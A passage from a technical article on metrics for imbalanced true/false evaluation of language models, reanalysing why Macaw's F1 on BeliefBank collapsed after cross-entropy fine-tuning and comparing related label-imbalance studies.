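Macro-F1 is the average of F1 on the true class and F1 on the false class. It is 0.77 for model A and 0.47 for the all-false model, whose F1 on the false class is 0.95. A reader who does not know this baseline could think a model that scores 0.47 is weak but functioning. The name is also ambiguous, because some researchers average precision and recall over the classes first and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz notes that the two versions can differ by up to 0.5. In the 42 papers he examined on shared tasks (competitions between language-processing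 systems), macro-F1 was the most common measure, but fewer than a quarter of the papers gave a formula for the measure they used.

| Model | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0 (by convention) |
| Always "true" | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 (by convention) |
| Ten hits, no false alarms | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Model A | 0.585 | 0.775 | 0.77 | 0.54 |

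For BeliefBank, F1 on the true class is a sensible choice because an all-false model scores zero and no model that always gives the same answer scores above 0.18. Balanced accuracy is easier to compare between fact sets with different shares of true facts. Opitz declines to name a best measure and suggests reporting several, including the recall for each class when there are only a few classes.

### A model that ranks facts correctly but never answers "true"

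All of these scores are calculated from the model's answers without the probabilities behind them, so they can't show whether the model has lost its knowledge or only gives "true" too low a probability. Ranking measures can show this because they use the probabilities to check whether true facts score higher than false ones.

The most common threshold-free measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly drawn true fact a higher probability of being true than a randomly drawn false one, with ties counting as half. A model that gives every statement the same probability scores 0.5, and one that ranks every true fact above every false one scores 1.

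Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.36 to 200 of the 1,000 statements, of which 72 are true, and 0.035 to the other 800, of which 28 are true. These probabilities are well calibrated. Since they are all below one half, the model answers "false" every time, so F1 is 0 and balanced accuracy is 0.5. But AUROC is 0.79, so the model still separates true statements from false ones to a useful degree.

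However, a high AUROC doesn't mean that the answers are good, and this model would still answer "false" to every question. Hand and colleagues point out that ranking measures either average over many thresholds or use only the order of the scores, so the model with the best AUROC may not be the best at the threshold in use.

Researchers disagree about how much weight AUROC deserves. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assessed 32 measures against two desirable characteristics and found that F1 was the only one with neither. It recommends AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome. Chicco and Jurman (2023) argue in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* that MCC should be the standard instead.

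Sources disagree partly about whether class imbalance affects AUROC. Chicco and Jurman's 2020 paper describes AUROC as sensitive to imbalance, while Collot and colleagues call it independent of the class ratio. By the definition above, Collot and colleagues are right, because AUROC compares one fact drawn from each class, so the ratio between the classes does not affect it. But the same AUROC can go with much lower precision when true facts are rare, which is a reason to also look at the precision-recall curve. This curve, which Chicco and Jurman prefer, plots precision against recall at every threshold.

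For a model that answers "false" to everything, the plot of probabilities may be the most useful of these tools. Separate histograms for true and false facts would show whether the probabilities of the two groups still differ and whether both groups lie below one half.

### Why self-consistency is a poor alarm

Papers on BeliefBank usually report self-consistency beside F1. This is the fraction of rules that a model obeys among those whose antecedent it believes:

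self-consistency = 1 − (broken rules with a believed antecedent) / (all rules with a believed antecedent)

If a model answers "false" to "an albatross is a bird", the score leaves out the rule that an albatross has wings if it is a bird. A model that answers "false" to everything rejects the antecedent of every rule, so no rules are counted and its score is zero divided by zero.

The measure comes from *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019). It counts only cases where the model believes the antecedent, so a model can't look consistent just by rejecting antecedents. Li, Gupta and colleagues tested BERT on the rule that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. BERT broke the rule in 19% of all sentence pairs, but in 60% of the pairs where the rule applied.

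Li and colleagues advise reading both figures together. That works for a model that labels a fair number of antecedents true, but if a model answers "false" to everything, the first figure is a perfect 0% and the second is undefined.

A failed model will often answer "true" a few times, and its self-consistency score then depends on those few answers. If it answers "true" to the antecedents of four rules and breaks one of the rules, it scores 0.75. A working model that answers "true" to 200 antecedents and breaks 34 of the rules scores 0.83. The two scores are similar, but the first is based on only four rules, too few to tell us much about the model. When Calanzone and colleagues fine-tuned Macaw, F1 on the test facts fell from 0.81 to 0.03, while self-consistency only fell from 0.83 to 0.72.

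In a more extreme case, they trained a version of Llama 2 solely to give opposite answers to a statement and its negation. When they asked it to reply "right" or "wrong", its F1 was 0.00, and it gave a statement and its negation the same answer almost every time. Its self-consistency was 0.00 on ordinary rules and 1.00 on reversed ones, such as "if a daffodil is not mortal, it is not a flower".

The perfect score follows from the formula for reversed rules, which counts a violation only when the model answers "true" to a negated statement. The zero may have arisen either because the model answered "true" to a handful of antecedents and broke every rule that applied, or because the software returned 0 for zero divided by zero. Hand and colleagues warn that undefined scores can produce misleading values without the user noticing.

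The same asymmetry can bias a system that revises a model's answers to make them consistent. Suppose a belief implies ten statements, and the model labels two of them false. Keeping the belief as true breaks two rules, while changing it to "false" satisfies all ten. Mitchell and colleagues noticed this in ConCoRD and gave extra weight to cases where both parts of a rule are true, which consistently improved its results.

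Calanzone and colleagues also report a version of the score that uses the correct labels, instead of the model's own beliefs, to decide which antecedents are true, so every model is tested on the same rules. The Llama 2 version with an F1 of 0.00 scored 0.30 on this measure, while two versions with an F1 above 0.9 scored 0.92 and 1.00. Researchers who prefer the original score can make it more informative by stating how many rules it covers.

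### What to report

Four pieces of information are enough to expose an all-false model:

- **The share of true facts in the test set.** Without it, readers cannot work out what a constant model would score.
- **The share of "true" answers.** If 10% of the facts are true and the model answers "true" to 1% of them, the problem is obvious. Replies that are neither "true" nor "false" need their own figure.
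- **The four counts.** Readers can calculate accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy and MCC from them. *M-ArtAgent* (2026), a paper on detecting influence between artists, defines its measures in terms of these counts.
- **The scores of both constant models.** *M-ArtAgent* gives these for always answering "yes" on its balanced test: an F1 of 66.7%, but a balanced accuracy of 50%. On a mostly false set, the scores for always answering "false" matter just as much.

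## What happened when a model was fine-tuned on BeliefBank?

When Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw on BeliefBank facts with ordinary cross-entropy, its F1 on new animals and plants fell from 0.81 to 0.03. But when they drew the training facts at random from the whole calibration set, cross-entropy training raised F1 to as much as 0.97. The drop therefore depended on which facts they trained on.

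### The design of the experiment

Tafjord and Clark built Macaw on UnifiedQA, an earlier question-answering model based on the general language model T5. Kassner and colleagues say Macaw was trained on about 400,000 question-answer pairs. Calanzone and colleagues fine-tuned the 770-million-parameter version on calibration facts, which concern seven entities: an albatross, an ant, an adder, an ape, a cypress, a daffodil and a computer. They then tested it on the silver facts, which concern other animals and plants.

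A good test score therefore requires the model to apply what it learned about one entity, such as the albatross, to another, such as the cockerel. The researchers found that many of Macaw's internal representations of the training and test entities were similar, and they suggest this may explain why transfer works. They warn, however, that the similarities may not reflect the features of meaning that matter here.

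The facts fall into two groups according to their role in the rules. T1 facts include the antecedents of rules, though some are also consequents of other rules. T2 facts occur only as consequents. In the rule "if an albatross is a bird, an albatross can fly", "an albatross is a bird" is a T1 fact, and "an albatross can fly" is a T2 fact if it isn't the antecedent of another rule.

| | T1 facts | T2 facts | Grounded constraints |
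|---|---|---|---|
| 7 training entities | 796 | 276 | 14,005 |
| 85 test entities | 9,504 | 3,132 | 169,913 |

In the main comparison, the model trained only on T1 facts, to test whether it could infer the consequents from the antecedents and the rules. Cross-entropy uses only the labels of the T1 facts. The semantic loss also penalises answers that break a rule, which gives the model indirect information about T2 facts.

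Training was short. The conference paper reports three passes through the data, with weight updates after every 64 or 256 facts, depending on how one reads the settings. That is between 9 and 37 updates for the 796 T1 facts. The earlier workshop paper reports five passes, but its scores are identical to those in Calanzone and colleagues' September 2024 preprint and in the final version, so it is unclear how many passes produced them.

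### Scores on new entities

These are the F1 scores on the test entities:

| Method | T1 facts (antecedents) | T2 facts (consequents) | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw without fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Cross-entropy on T1 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Semantic loss on T1 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| ConCoRD | – | – | 0.91 |

Fine-tuning with cross-entropy made Macaw worse at both kinds of fact, and most of all at the consequents, where it had initially scored 0.90. Fine-tuning with the semantic loss improved its scores on both.

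ConCoRD doesn't change Macaw's weights, so training can't bias it towards answering "false". Mitchell and colleagues first have Macaw answer all the questions about an entity. A second language model then predicts which pairs of answers imply or contradict each other. Finally, a solver looks for the set of answers that best fits both Macaw's confidence and these predictions. For example, if Macaw answers that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate, the solver can drop the answer that conflicts with more of the others.

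Most of ConCoRD's improvement over Macaw came from contradictions. Mitchell and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.831 for Macaw alone and 0.914 with the full method. Using only contradictions gave 0.892, while using only implications gave 0.827, slightly below Macaw alone. This fits Macaw's original tendency to accept false statements, since contradicting a well-supported belief is a reason to reject a statement.

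### Where the true facts are

T2 facts make up only a quarter of the test set, but each overall score in the table is much closer to the T2 score than to the T1 score. This is because the F1 of a whole set is an average of the F1 of its parts, weighted by each part's number of true facts plus the number of "true" answers the model gives there. False statements that the model rejects add nothing to the weight, so T2 must contain a large share of the true facts.

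The scores give a rough estimate of how much the share of true facts differs between T1 and T2. After cross-entropy training on a random 75% of the calibration facts, Macaw scored 0.69 on T1, 1.00 on T2 and 0.97 overall for the training entities. These scores are consistent if T1 has about a tenth of the weight in the overall score. If 10% of the 1,072 calibration facts are true, T1 contains roughly ten of the 107 true facts and T2 contains the rest. Because the published scores are rounded, the number in T1 could be from about 5 to 15. On this estimate, only about 1% of the T1 facts are true, compared with about 35% of the T2 facts.

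This difference fits how Kassner and colleagues built the dataset. Each entity has about 112 T1 facts, close to the 121 general concepts behind the rules, so many T1 facts are probably category statements such as "an albatross is a fish". Almost all of these are false for any one entity. T2 facts are more likely to be properties that many kinds of thing share, such as having wings or being mortal.

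When Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw on T1 alone, they probably gave it about ten true facts and nearly 800 false ones. That is far more skewed than the whole dataset's nine-to-one ratio.

### How few true facts an F1 of 0.03 represents

Since its F1 was not quite zero, Macaw must still have recognised a few true facts. If all its "true" answers were right, its recall would be

recall = F1 / (2 − F1) = 0.03 / 1.97 ≈ 1.5%

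If a tenth of the test facts are true, that is about 19 out of 1,264.

Lower precision would hardly change this. If only 10% of Macaw's "true" answers were right, which is what random guessing would achieve, recall would be 1.8%. Recall could be much higher only if Macaw did considerably worse than guessing. Before fine-tuning, Macaw's F1 was 0.81, which requires a recall of at least 68%.

The same calculation gives a recall of about 7% on T1 facts and 0.5% on T2 facts. Macaw therefore missed almost all the properties it had previously got right, such as whether an animal can breathe or a flower is mortal.

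### Scores on the training entities

Overfitting does not explain the collapse, because Macaw scored poorly even on the entities it was trained on. After cross-entropy training on T1, it scored 0.46 on T1, 0.08 on T2 and 0.14 overall. If it had memorised the T1 facts, it would have scored close to 1 on them, as the model trained with the semantic loss did (0.98).

Macaw's score on these T1 facts had been 0.47 before training, so training on them did not raise its score. Its behaviour may still have changed a great deal. Suppose ten of the T1 facts are true. A model that answers "true" to all ten and to 23 false ones has an F1 of 0.47, while a model that answers "true" to only three, all of them true, has an F1 of 0.46. A shift from the first pattern to the second would fit both Macaw's earlier tendency to answer "true" too often and the collapse on the other facts.

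T1 contains so few true facts that its score also depends on a handful of answers. The T2 score is firmer evidence because T2 contains most of the true facts. That score fell from 0.84 to 0.08, even though the statements were about the same seven entities Macaw had just trained on.

With cross-entropy, overall F1 is low on the training entities (0.14) but even lower on new ones (0.03). These scores don't support Calanzone and colleagues' statement that the problem is "accentuated" on the training entities.

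### Training on a random sample of facts

In a second set of runs, Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw on random samples of all the calibration facts, so T2 facts were included. The F1 scores on the test entities were as follows:

| Sample of calibration facts | Loss | T1 facts | T2 facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (about 54 facts) | Cross-entropy | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| | Semantic loss | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
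| 10% (about 107 facts) | Cross-entropy | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| | Semantic loss | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 75% (about 804 facts) | Cross-entropy | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| | Semantic loss | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The random 75% sample has 804 facts and the T1 set has 796, but training on the sample gave an F1 of 0.97 and training on T1 gave 0.03. A shortage of training facts therefore can't be the cause of the collapse. Two other differences could matter, since the sample contained T2 facts and a larger share of its facts were true.

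Even 54 random facts were enough to avoid the collapse, but F1 still fell from 0.81 to 0.72. Most of the damage was on T1, where F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.23. A sample of this size would contain only about five true facts on average, probably fewer than the T1 set. With so few, the result could also depend heavily on which facts were drawn.

Fine-tuning with cross-entropy on 107 facts gave an overall score of 0.91, the same as ConCoRD's. It used no solver or second model but, unlike ConCoRD, it needed labelled facts to train on.

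The semantic loss clearly outscored cross-entropy with the 5% sample, 0.81 to 0.72. That advantage disappeared with the 10% sample, where cross-entropy scored 0.91 and the semantic loss 0.89. The paper reports only one score for each setting, so a gap of 0.02 could be chance.

Calanzone and colleagues nevertheless describe the semantic loss as better when training data is scarce, as they consider it to be in both the 5% and 10% samples. Other measures partly support this. At 10%, the semantic loss scored higher on self-consistency (0.93 against 0.90) and on overall F1 for the training entities (0.89 against 0.85). But for recognising true facts about new entities, it was ahead only with the smallest sample.

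They also say that with 75% of the facts, a model trained with cross-entropy can "cheat" by learning the consequents directly. They compare this to memorising one row of a truth table instead of learning the rule. The objection is fair if the purpose is to test whether a model can reason from antecedents to consequents. It matters less to someone who only wants correct answers, because labelling some consequents was enough for the model to apply what it had learned to new test entities.

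### The explanation from Calanzone and colleagues

Calanzone and colleagues attribute the collapse to class imbalance. About 10% of the facts are true and about 90% are false, so, they write, "the model tends to label any statement as 'false'". They give this explanation in one sentence and do not test it separately, for instance by training on a balanced set of T1 facts.

Calanzone and colleagues gave a second reason in the paper they presented at an ICLR 2024 workshop on reliable and responsible foundation models, which is that training on T1 facts introduces no knowledge about the consequents. They left this reason out of the later versions. It could explain why Macaw failed to improve on T2 facts, but not by itself why its score on them fell from 0.90 to 0.01.

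## Does the ratio of true to false explain the whole result?

Class imbalance probably explains most of Macaw's collapse. The T1 facts, which led to the collapse, contain very few true statements, perhaps one in eighty. The nine-to-one ratio that Calanzone and colleagues cite does not explain it, because fine-tuning on random samples with that ratio raised Macaw's F1 to 0.97. Class imbalance explains much less of Llama 2's poor performance after cross-entropy training. The estimates below are calculated from the published scores and do not appear in the papers.

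### The share of true facts in each half of the test

Overall F1 is a weighted average of the scores on T1 facts (antecedents) and T2 facts (consequents). If T is the number of true facts in each part and Y the number of "true" answers, then

overall F1 = w × F1 on T1 + (1 − w) × F1 on T2

w = (T₁ + Y₁) / (T₁ + Y₁ + T₂ + Y₂)

The published table gives all three F1 scores, so we can solve for w. For Macaw before fine-tuning, 0.81 = 0.52w + 0.90(1 − w), which gives w = 0.24. The published scores have only two decimals, so each estimate of w has a range.

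| Model | Weight of T1 facts (w) | Range allowed by rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw without fine-tuning | 0.24 | 0.21–0.26 |
| Cross-entropy on T1 | 0.17 | 0.08–0.25 |
| Cross-entropy on 5% of all facts | 0.11 | 0.09–0.13 |
| Cross-entropy on 10% of all facts | 0.14 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Cross-entropy on 75% of all facts | 0.14 | 0.07–0.21 |

T1 facts make up three quarters of the test set. If they also made up three quarters of the true facts, an accurate model would have a w of about 0.75, but none of the rows is close to that.

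The weight equals T1's share of the true facts in two situations. One is when the model almost never answers "true", so Y is negligible, which is roughly what happened after training on T1. The other is when nearly all its answers are right, so Y is close to T, which is roughly what happened after training on 75% of all facts. The two models give similar estimates of the share, 17% and 14%. The untrained model has a higher weight because it answered "true" to too many false statements, which inflates Y₁ in particular.

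If we use 14% and the published figure of one true fact in ten, about 180 of the 9,504 T1 test facts (2%) are true, compared with about 1,090 of the 3,132 T2 facts (35%). Because the 75% row is rounded, the share of true facts could be anywhere from 1% to 3% for T1 and from 31% to 38% for T2. The scores on the training entities imply similar shares, about 1% for T1 and 35% for T2.

The forward implications in Kassner and colleagues' dataset only pass on the label "true", so a statement that appears only as the conclusion of such rules should usually be true. This suggests that the share of true facts in T2 might be even higher. But if every T2 fact were true, T2 alone would bring the share of true facts in the test set to 25%, so either many T2 facts are false or the published figure of about 10% is too low. The dataset is public, so counting the labels in each part would settle this. In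 both cases, T2 has a much higher share of true facts than T1.

### Training on T1 and testing on T2

A difference in the share of true facts between training and test sets is called label shift. Macaw was trained on a set with about ten true facts in 796. Most of the true facts in its test set belonged to T2, where about one statement in three was true.

Macaw's scores before training show why this could be so harmful. On the T1 facts about the seven training entities, its F1 was 0.47. If it recognised nearly all the true ones, as it did in the 2021 test, its precision there was

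F1 / (2 − F1) = 0.47 / 1.53 ≈ 0.31

So fewer than a third of Macaw's "true" answers on these facts were right. That share could have been above one half only if Macaw had missed more than 55% of the true T1 facts. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, so the simplest way to lower the loss is to assign a probability of about 0.3 to each fact that Macaw used to call "true". That is below the decision threshold, so the model would now answer "false" every time.

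Macaw's F1 on the whole calibration set was 0.78, so its precision was at least 0.64. A model that learned the same simple lesson from a random sample would therefore keep answering "true" where it had before. If this argument is right, the T1 set and the 75% sample should push Macaw in opposite directions, as they did. The argument doesn't depend on the estimated number of true facts in T1, which is the least certain part of the calculation.

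The damage should be worst when the model moves to facts that are more often true. By Bayes' rule, a model that has learned the right odds for its training set needs a correction for the new share of true facts:

correct odds = learned odds × [π_test / (1 − π_test)] / [π_train / (1 − π_train)]

Ten of the 796 training facts are true, compared with 35% of the test facts, so the correction factor is about 42. Suppose a T2 fact should get a probability of 0.97, or odds of about 32 to 1. Without the correction, the model gives it odds of 0.76 to 1, a probability of 0.43, and answers "false". A model could therefore have good evidence for most of the true T2 facts and still reject them.

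Very few T2 facts were enough to prevent this. The random 5% sample would contain about 40 facts from T1, probably with one true fact among them or none, and 14 from T2, about five of them true. With that sample, Macaw still scored 0.78 on T2 test facts.

### Reasons to doubt a pure change of ratio

The correction above assumes that only the share of true facts changes, and that true facts look the same in both sets. The second assumption is unlikely to hold, because T1 facts are probably mostly about categories and T2 facts more often about properties. Including T2 facts in a sample raises the share of true facts, but it also gives the model examples of questions about properties where the right answer is "true". The published runs change both the share and the kind of true facts at the same time.

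After the collapse, recall was about 7% on T1 and 0.5% on T2, which suggests that the kind of fact matters too. A uniform shift towards "false" doesn't obviously explain why T2 suffered more, since Macaw had started with a much better F1 there. The pattern makes more sense if the model learned a little from T1 about which category statements are true and nothing about properties. Calanzone and colleagues' workshop paper gave lack of knowledge about consequents as a second reason, which may therefore deserve more weight than they later gave it.

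The F1 scores for T1 and T2 are also hard to compare with each other, because F1 itself depends on the share of true facts. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling the output of language models, writes this dependence out. If r is recall and a is the share of false statements that the model accepts, then

F1 = 2r / [2r + a(1 − π)/π + (1 − r)]

The paper's remedy is a "calibrated" F1, which replaces π with a fixed reference share so that scores from different sets can be compared. If untrained Macaw had a recall of 98% on T1 and 2% of the facts were true, its F1 of 0.52 means that it accepted just under 4% of the false statements. With the same error rates and a 35% share of true facts, its F1 would be 0.96. Macaw's low initial score on antecedents therefore mostly reflects how rare true antecedents are, and is poor evidence that it knew less about categories than about properties.

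### The semantic loss received more training

The two losses also appear to differ in how much training each pass involves, which makes them harder to compare. Cross-entropy training on T1 used 796 facts per pass through the data. The semantic loss has a term for each grounded constraint, and the calibration set has 14,005 of these. Calanzone and colleagues describe looping over every constraint during training, which would mean about 18 times as many loss terms per pass. Each constraint links two facts, so the model would also produce about 35 times as many fact probabilities.

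The number of weight updates depends on whether each one used 64 or 256 examples, which the conference paper leaves unclear.

| Loss, over three passes | Updates at 256 examples each | Updates at 64 examples each |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on 796 T1 facts | about 9 | about 37 |
| Semantic loss on 14,005 constraints | about 164 | about 656 |

If both losses used the same number of examples per update, the semantic loss had about 18 times as many updates as the other. If one used 64 examples per update and the other 256, the ratio could be as low as four or as high as 70. The five passes in the workshop paper would raise all four update counts by two thirds. That paper reports a training time of about 35 minutes per model but doesn't give separate times for the two losses.

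A network that learns the label shares first and the exceptions later needs enough updates to get to the exceptions, and the cross-entropy model may have had too few. A fairer comparison would give it about 53 passes over T1, to match the number of loss terms in three passes over the constraints. This might still not help much on T2, since the model could just memorise the ten or so true facts in T1.

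A shortage of updates can't be the whole cause of the collapse, though. Cross-entropy training on the 75% sample used almost the same number of updates, and F1 rose. The 5% sample contains fewer examples than a single update uses, which suggests about one update per pass, yet Macaw's F1 fell only to 0.72. Unequal training therefore explains the semantic loss's large advantage over cross-entropy on T1 better than it explains cross-entropy's failure there.

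### Replies that are neither "true" nor "false"

The published F1 scores can't show how often Macaw answered "false", because Calanzone and colleagues also counted replies that didn't follow its fixed answer template as "false".

Their tests of Llama 2 on another dataset show how much this can matter. EntailmentBank is a collection of short science statements arranged in chains of reasoning, and the researchers treated all 2,635 of its statements as true. They counted the replies of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model for two pairs of labels:

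| Labels offered | Affirmative | Negative | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" / "no" | 1,188 | 6 | 1,441 |
| "true" / "false" | 615 | 1,742 | 278 |

With "yes" and "no" as the answer words, the model almost never answered "no". But if every reply that was neither "yes" nor "no" were counted as "false", the model would appear to reject 55% of the statements. With "true" and "false" as the answer words, the same model did reject most of the statements. Counting unusable replies separately is the only way to distinguish the two cases. One fine-tuned version, trained to give opposite answers to a statement and its negation, never replied "false" to these statements, but 64% of its replies were neither "true" nor "false".

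Macaw is less likely to have had this problem. It had already learned its template before the BeliefBank experiments, and the models trained on random samples must have given valid replies to score as high as 0.97. Invalid replies could explain the F1 of 0.03 only if training on T1 made Macaw stop following its template, while training on a random sample with the same two answers did not. That seems unlikely, but the papers don't report how many of Macaw's replies were invalid, so some of the supposed "false" answers may have been something else.

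### Llama 2 after cross-entropy training

Calanzone and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with cross-entropy, this time on T1 and T2 together, the mixture that had worked so well for Macaw. To save memory, they compressed the model's weights and trained a small set of additional weights, a common method known as LoRA. Llama 2's average F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.21 on the test entities and from 0.29 to 0.14 on the training entities.

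These averages cover four ways of wording the labels, and the results for the four differ widely:

| Labels | Test entities, before | Test entities, after | Training entities, before | Training entities, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "true" / "false" | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| "yes" / "no" | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| "correct" / "incorrect" | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| "right" / "wrong" | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

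The apparent improvement for "right" and "wrong" is probably a mistake in the table, where an average seems to have replaced a separate measurement. The 0.21 equals the average of the other three scores, and the same is true of all the consistency scores in that row. Without this pair, F1 on the test entities fell from 0.34 to 0.21. If the missing score was 0.02, as on the training entities, the average over all four pairs after training would be 0.16. The September 2024 preprint used only the first two pairs and reported a fall from 0.39 to 0.25.

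The share of true facts in the training set is the same whatever the labels are called, so it can't explain by itself why F1 barely changed with "true" and "false" but dropped by more than two thirds with "yes" and "no". The wording must matter too. The researchers trained the model with two sets of labels, picking one at random for each batch, so some of the other wordings were probably new to the model when it was tested. In the preprint, Calanzone and colleagues warn that the model's predictions vary with the format of the question and the labels.

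The model also got worse at predicting ordinary English. Perplexity, the exponential of a language model's average cross-entropy per token, measures how well the model predicts a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Llama 2's perplexity rose from 52 to 117 after cross-entropy training, while the versions trained with the semantic loss stayed between 62 and 67. The preprint gives the untrained model's perplexity as 62 in one row and 52 in another, but the rise is large from either starting point. Some of the fall in F1 could therefore be due to general damage to the model.

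Llama 2 may not have been answering "false" to everything. According to the preprint, any output other than the label for "true" counted as a negative answer, so many unusable replies could have contributed to the low scores. The Llama 2 result does show that training on a mixture with one true fact in ten can go badly, even though the same mixture worked well for Macaw. But the two experiments differ in the model, the training method and the wording of the questions, and any of these could explain the different results.

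### An experiment that would isolate the ratio

Macaw's worst and best runs with cross-entropy differed in both the kinds of facts in the training set and the share of them that were true. A table with one row for each kind of training set, using the shares estimated above, shows which combinations are missing.

| Training facts | About 1% true | About 10% true |
|---|---|---|
| T1 only | F1 of 0.03 | no published result |
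| T1 and T2 | no published result | F1 of 0.97 |

Researchers could fill the top right cell by training Macaw on the same T1 facts but drawing the true ones about eight times as often. They could fill the bottom left cell by taking a random sample of about 800 facts and replacing all but ten of the true ones with false ones. The number of updates, the wording of the questions and the test facts would have to stay the same. If the ratio is the main cause, the first change should prevent the collapse and the second should cause it again. If T1 training still fails when the true facts are drawn more often, the likelier cause is that the training data contained no consequents.

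Repeating the same ten true facts could lead the model to memorise them, which would weaken the test. A better version would use more entities. T1 has about two true facts per test entity, so moving 40 of the 85 test entities into the training set would add about 85 true facts and leave 45 entities for testing.

Each run should record how often the model answers "true" to true statements and to false ones, with unusable replies counted separately. It should also save the probability the model assigns to "true" for each statement. A pure change in the prior lowers the odds of "true" by the same factor for every statement, so the ranking of statements and the AUROC stay the same, even if F1 drops to zero. General damage to the model would scramble the ranking and lower AUROC too. Measuring F1 and AUROC every few updates would show whether the model was still recovering when training ended.

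The experiment would take only about 12 hours on one graphics processor, with five repeats of all four combinations at 35 minutes per run.

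## Do other language-model tasks show the same effect?

Fine-tuning on skewed labels also biases language models in other tasks, but a near-total collapse onto one answer is uncommon. The closest match to Macaw comes from cybersecurity. In most other studies, the models' answers shifted but still included the rarer label, and in a few the ratio of labels made little difference.

### Threat reports that are mostly "low"

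Security teams share reports of cyberattacks and grade each one as a high, medium or low threat. *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi, 2026) tested whether language models could assign these grades. Of the 1,136 training reports, 68% were labelled "low", 22% "medium" and 10% "high". The proportions were almost the same in the 486 test reports.

Before fine-tuning, the models tended to overrate threats, so they were biased against the most common label, as Macaw was. After fine-tuning on all 1,136 reports, they answered "low" for more than 90% of the test reports. They gave another grade to at most 48 reports, so they identified at most 31% of the 154 medium or high threats.

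The researchers then trained on only 111 reports from each class. The best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, reached a macro-F1 of 0.574 and an accuracy of 0.704. Always answering "low" would give a macro-F1 of 0.271 and an accuracy of 0.683. Four other models, given the reports in plain text, had macro-F1 scores between 0.41 and 0.55.

Here the researchers did manipulate the ratio, and two of the doubts about Macaw's result don't apply. The balanced set was less than a third as large and allowed about 83 weight updates instead of 284, so the models trained on the full set did worse despite more data and more training. Label shift can't be the cause, because the training and test shares matched. But Wang and colleagues give no macro-F1 for these models, saying only that it was poor. Threat grades are also partly a matter of judgement, so a report's text may be weak evidence of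 its grade, and the class ratio has the most influence when the evidence is weak.

### Reviews with more negative examples

Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, also changed the ratio on purpose, with less clear results. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to label 10,000 customer reviews from the online shop Flipkart as positive, neutral or negative. About 81% of the reviews in the dataset are positive and 14% negative, though the researchers put the negative share at around 20%, which is closer to the share of negative and neutral reviews combined. They trained a second model on a version of the data in which half the reviews were negative, and tested both models on other tasks.

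| Test set | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After the original reviews | After the half-negative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB), two labels | 51% | 77% | 58% |
| Toxic text, two labels | 38% | 39% or 49% | 50% |
| Amazon reviews, five labels | 32% | 39% | 39% |

Krishna and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how similar the training and test distributions are. They think balancing the classes may help with a task like toxicity, while keeping their natural skew can preserve useful expectations for film reviews.

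The results support this only weakly. IMDB has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the half-negative training set was probably closer to its label ratio, yet that model did worse. On the toxicity test, two tables in the paper give different accuracies for the model trained on the original reviews, so the gain from adding negative reviews is either 11 points or one point. In both cases accuracy only reaches 50%, which guessing would achieve on this test.

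Both models answered "negative" too often on IMDB, especially the one trained on half-negative data. The label ratio alone would not predict this for a model trained mostly on positive reviews. Krishna and colleagues suggest that review length played a part, since negative Flipkart reviews are longer than positive ones and the models may have learned to treat long reviews as negative. Changing the ratio shifted the answers, but neither model gave almost every review the same label.

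### Biases before fine-tuning

The same training ratio can also have different effects because models already differ before fine-tuning. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) gave 999 factual claims to six instruction-tuned models, which developers had already trained to follow requests, and required each model to answer "supports" or "refutes".

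| Model | False claims rejected | True claims accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 19% | 93% | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36% | 79% | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 67% | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 73% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56% | 58% | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80% | 29% | 0.54 |

The acceptance rates for true claims can be calculated from the other two columns. All six models were only slightly better than chance at telling true claims from false ones, but their biases differed widely. Mistral accepted nearly every claim, while Qwen2.5 14B rejected most claims, including 71% of the true ones.

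At these rates, Mistral would accept about 82% of the claims in a set where one in ten is true, and Qwen2.5 14B would accept about 21%. If their probabilities were close to 0 or 1, cross-entropy training would initially push Mistral towards "false" about six times as strongly as it would push Qwen2.5 14B. But a much smaller push would be enough to make Qwen2.5 14B answer "false" to everything.

De Lima and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on up to 200,000 labelled claims. The share of test claims that Llama 3.1 8B accepted fell from 62% to 54% after 10,000 examples, then rose to 86% after 200,000. Mistral's share fell from 88% to 53%. The published rates imply that about 59% of the test claims were true, so Mistral's share ended closer to that figure and Llama's ended further from it. Balanced accuracy stayed below 0.6 for both models.

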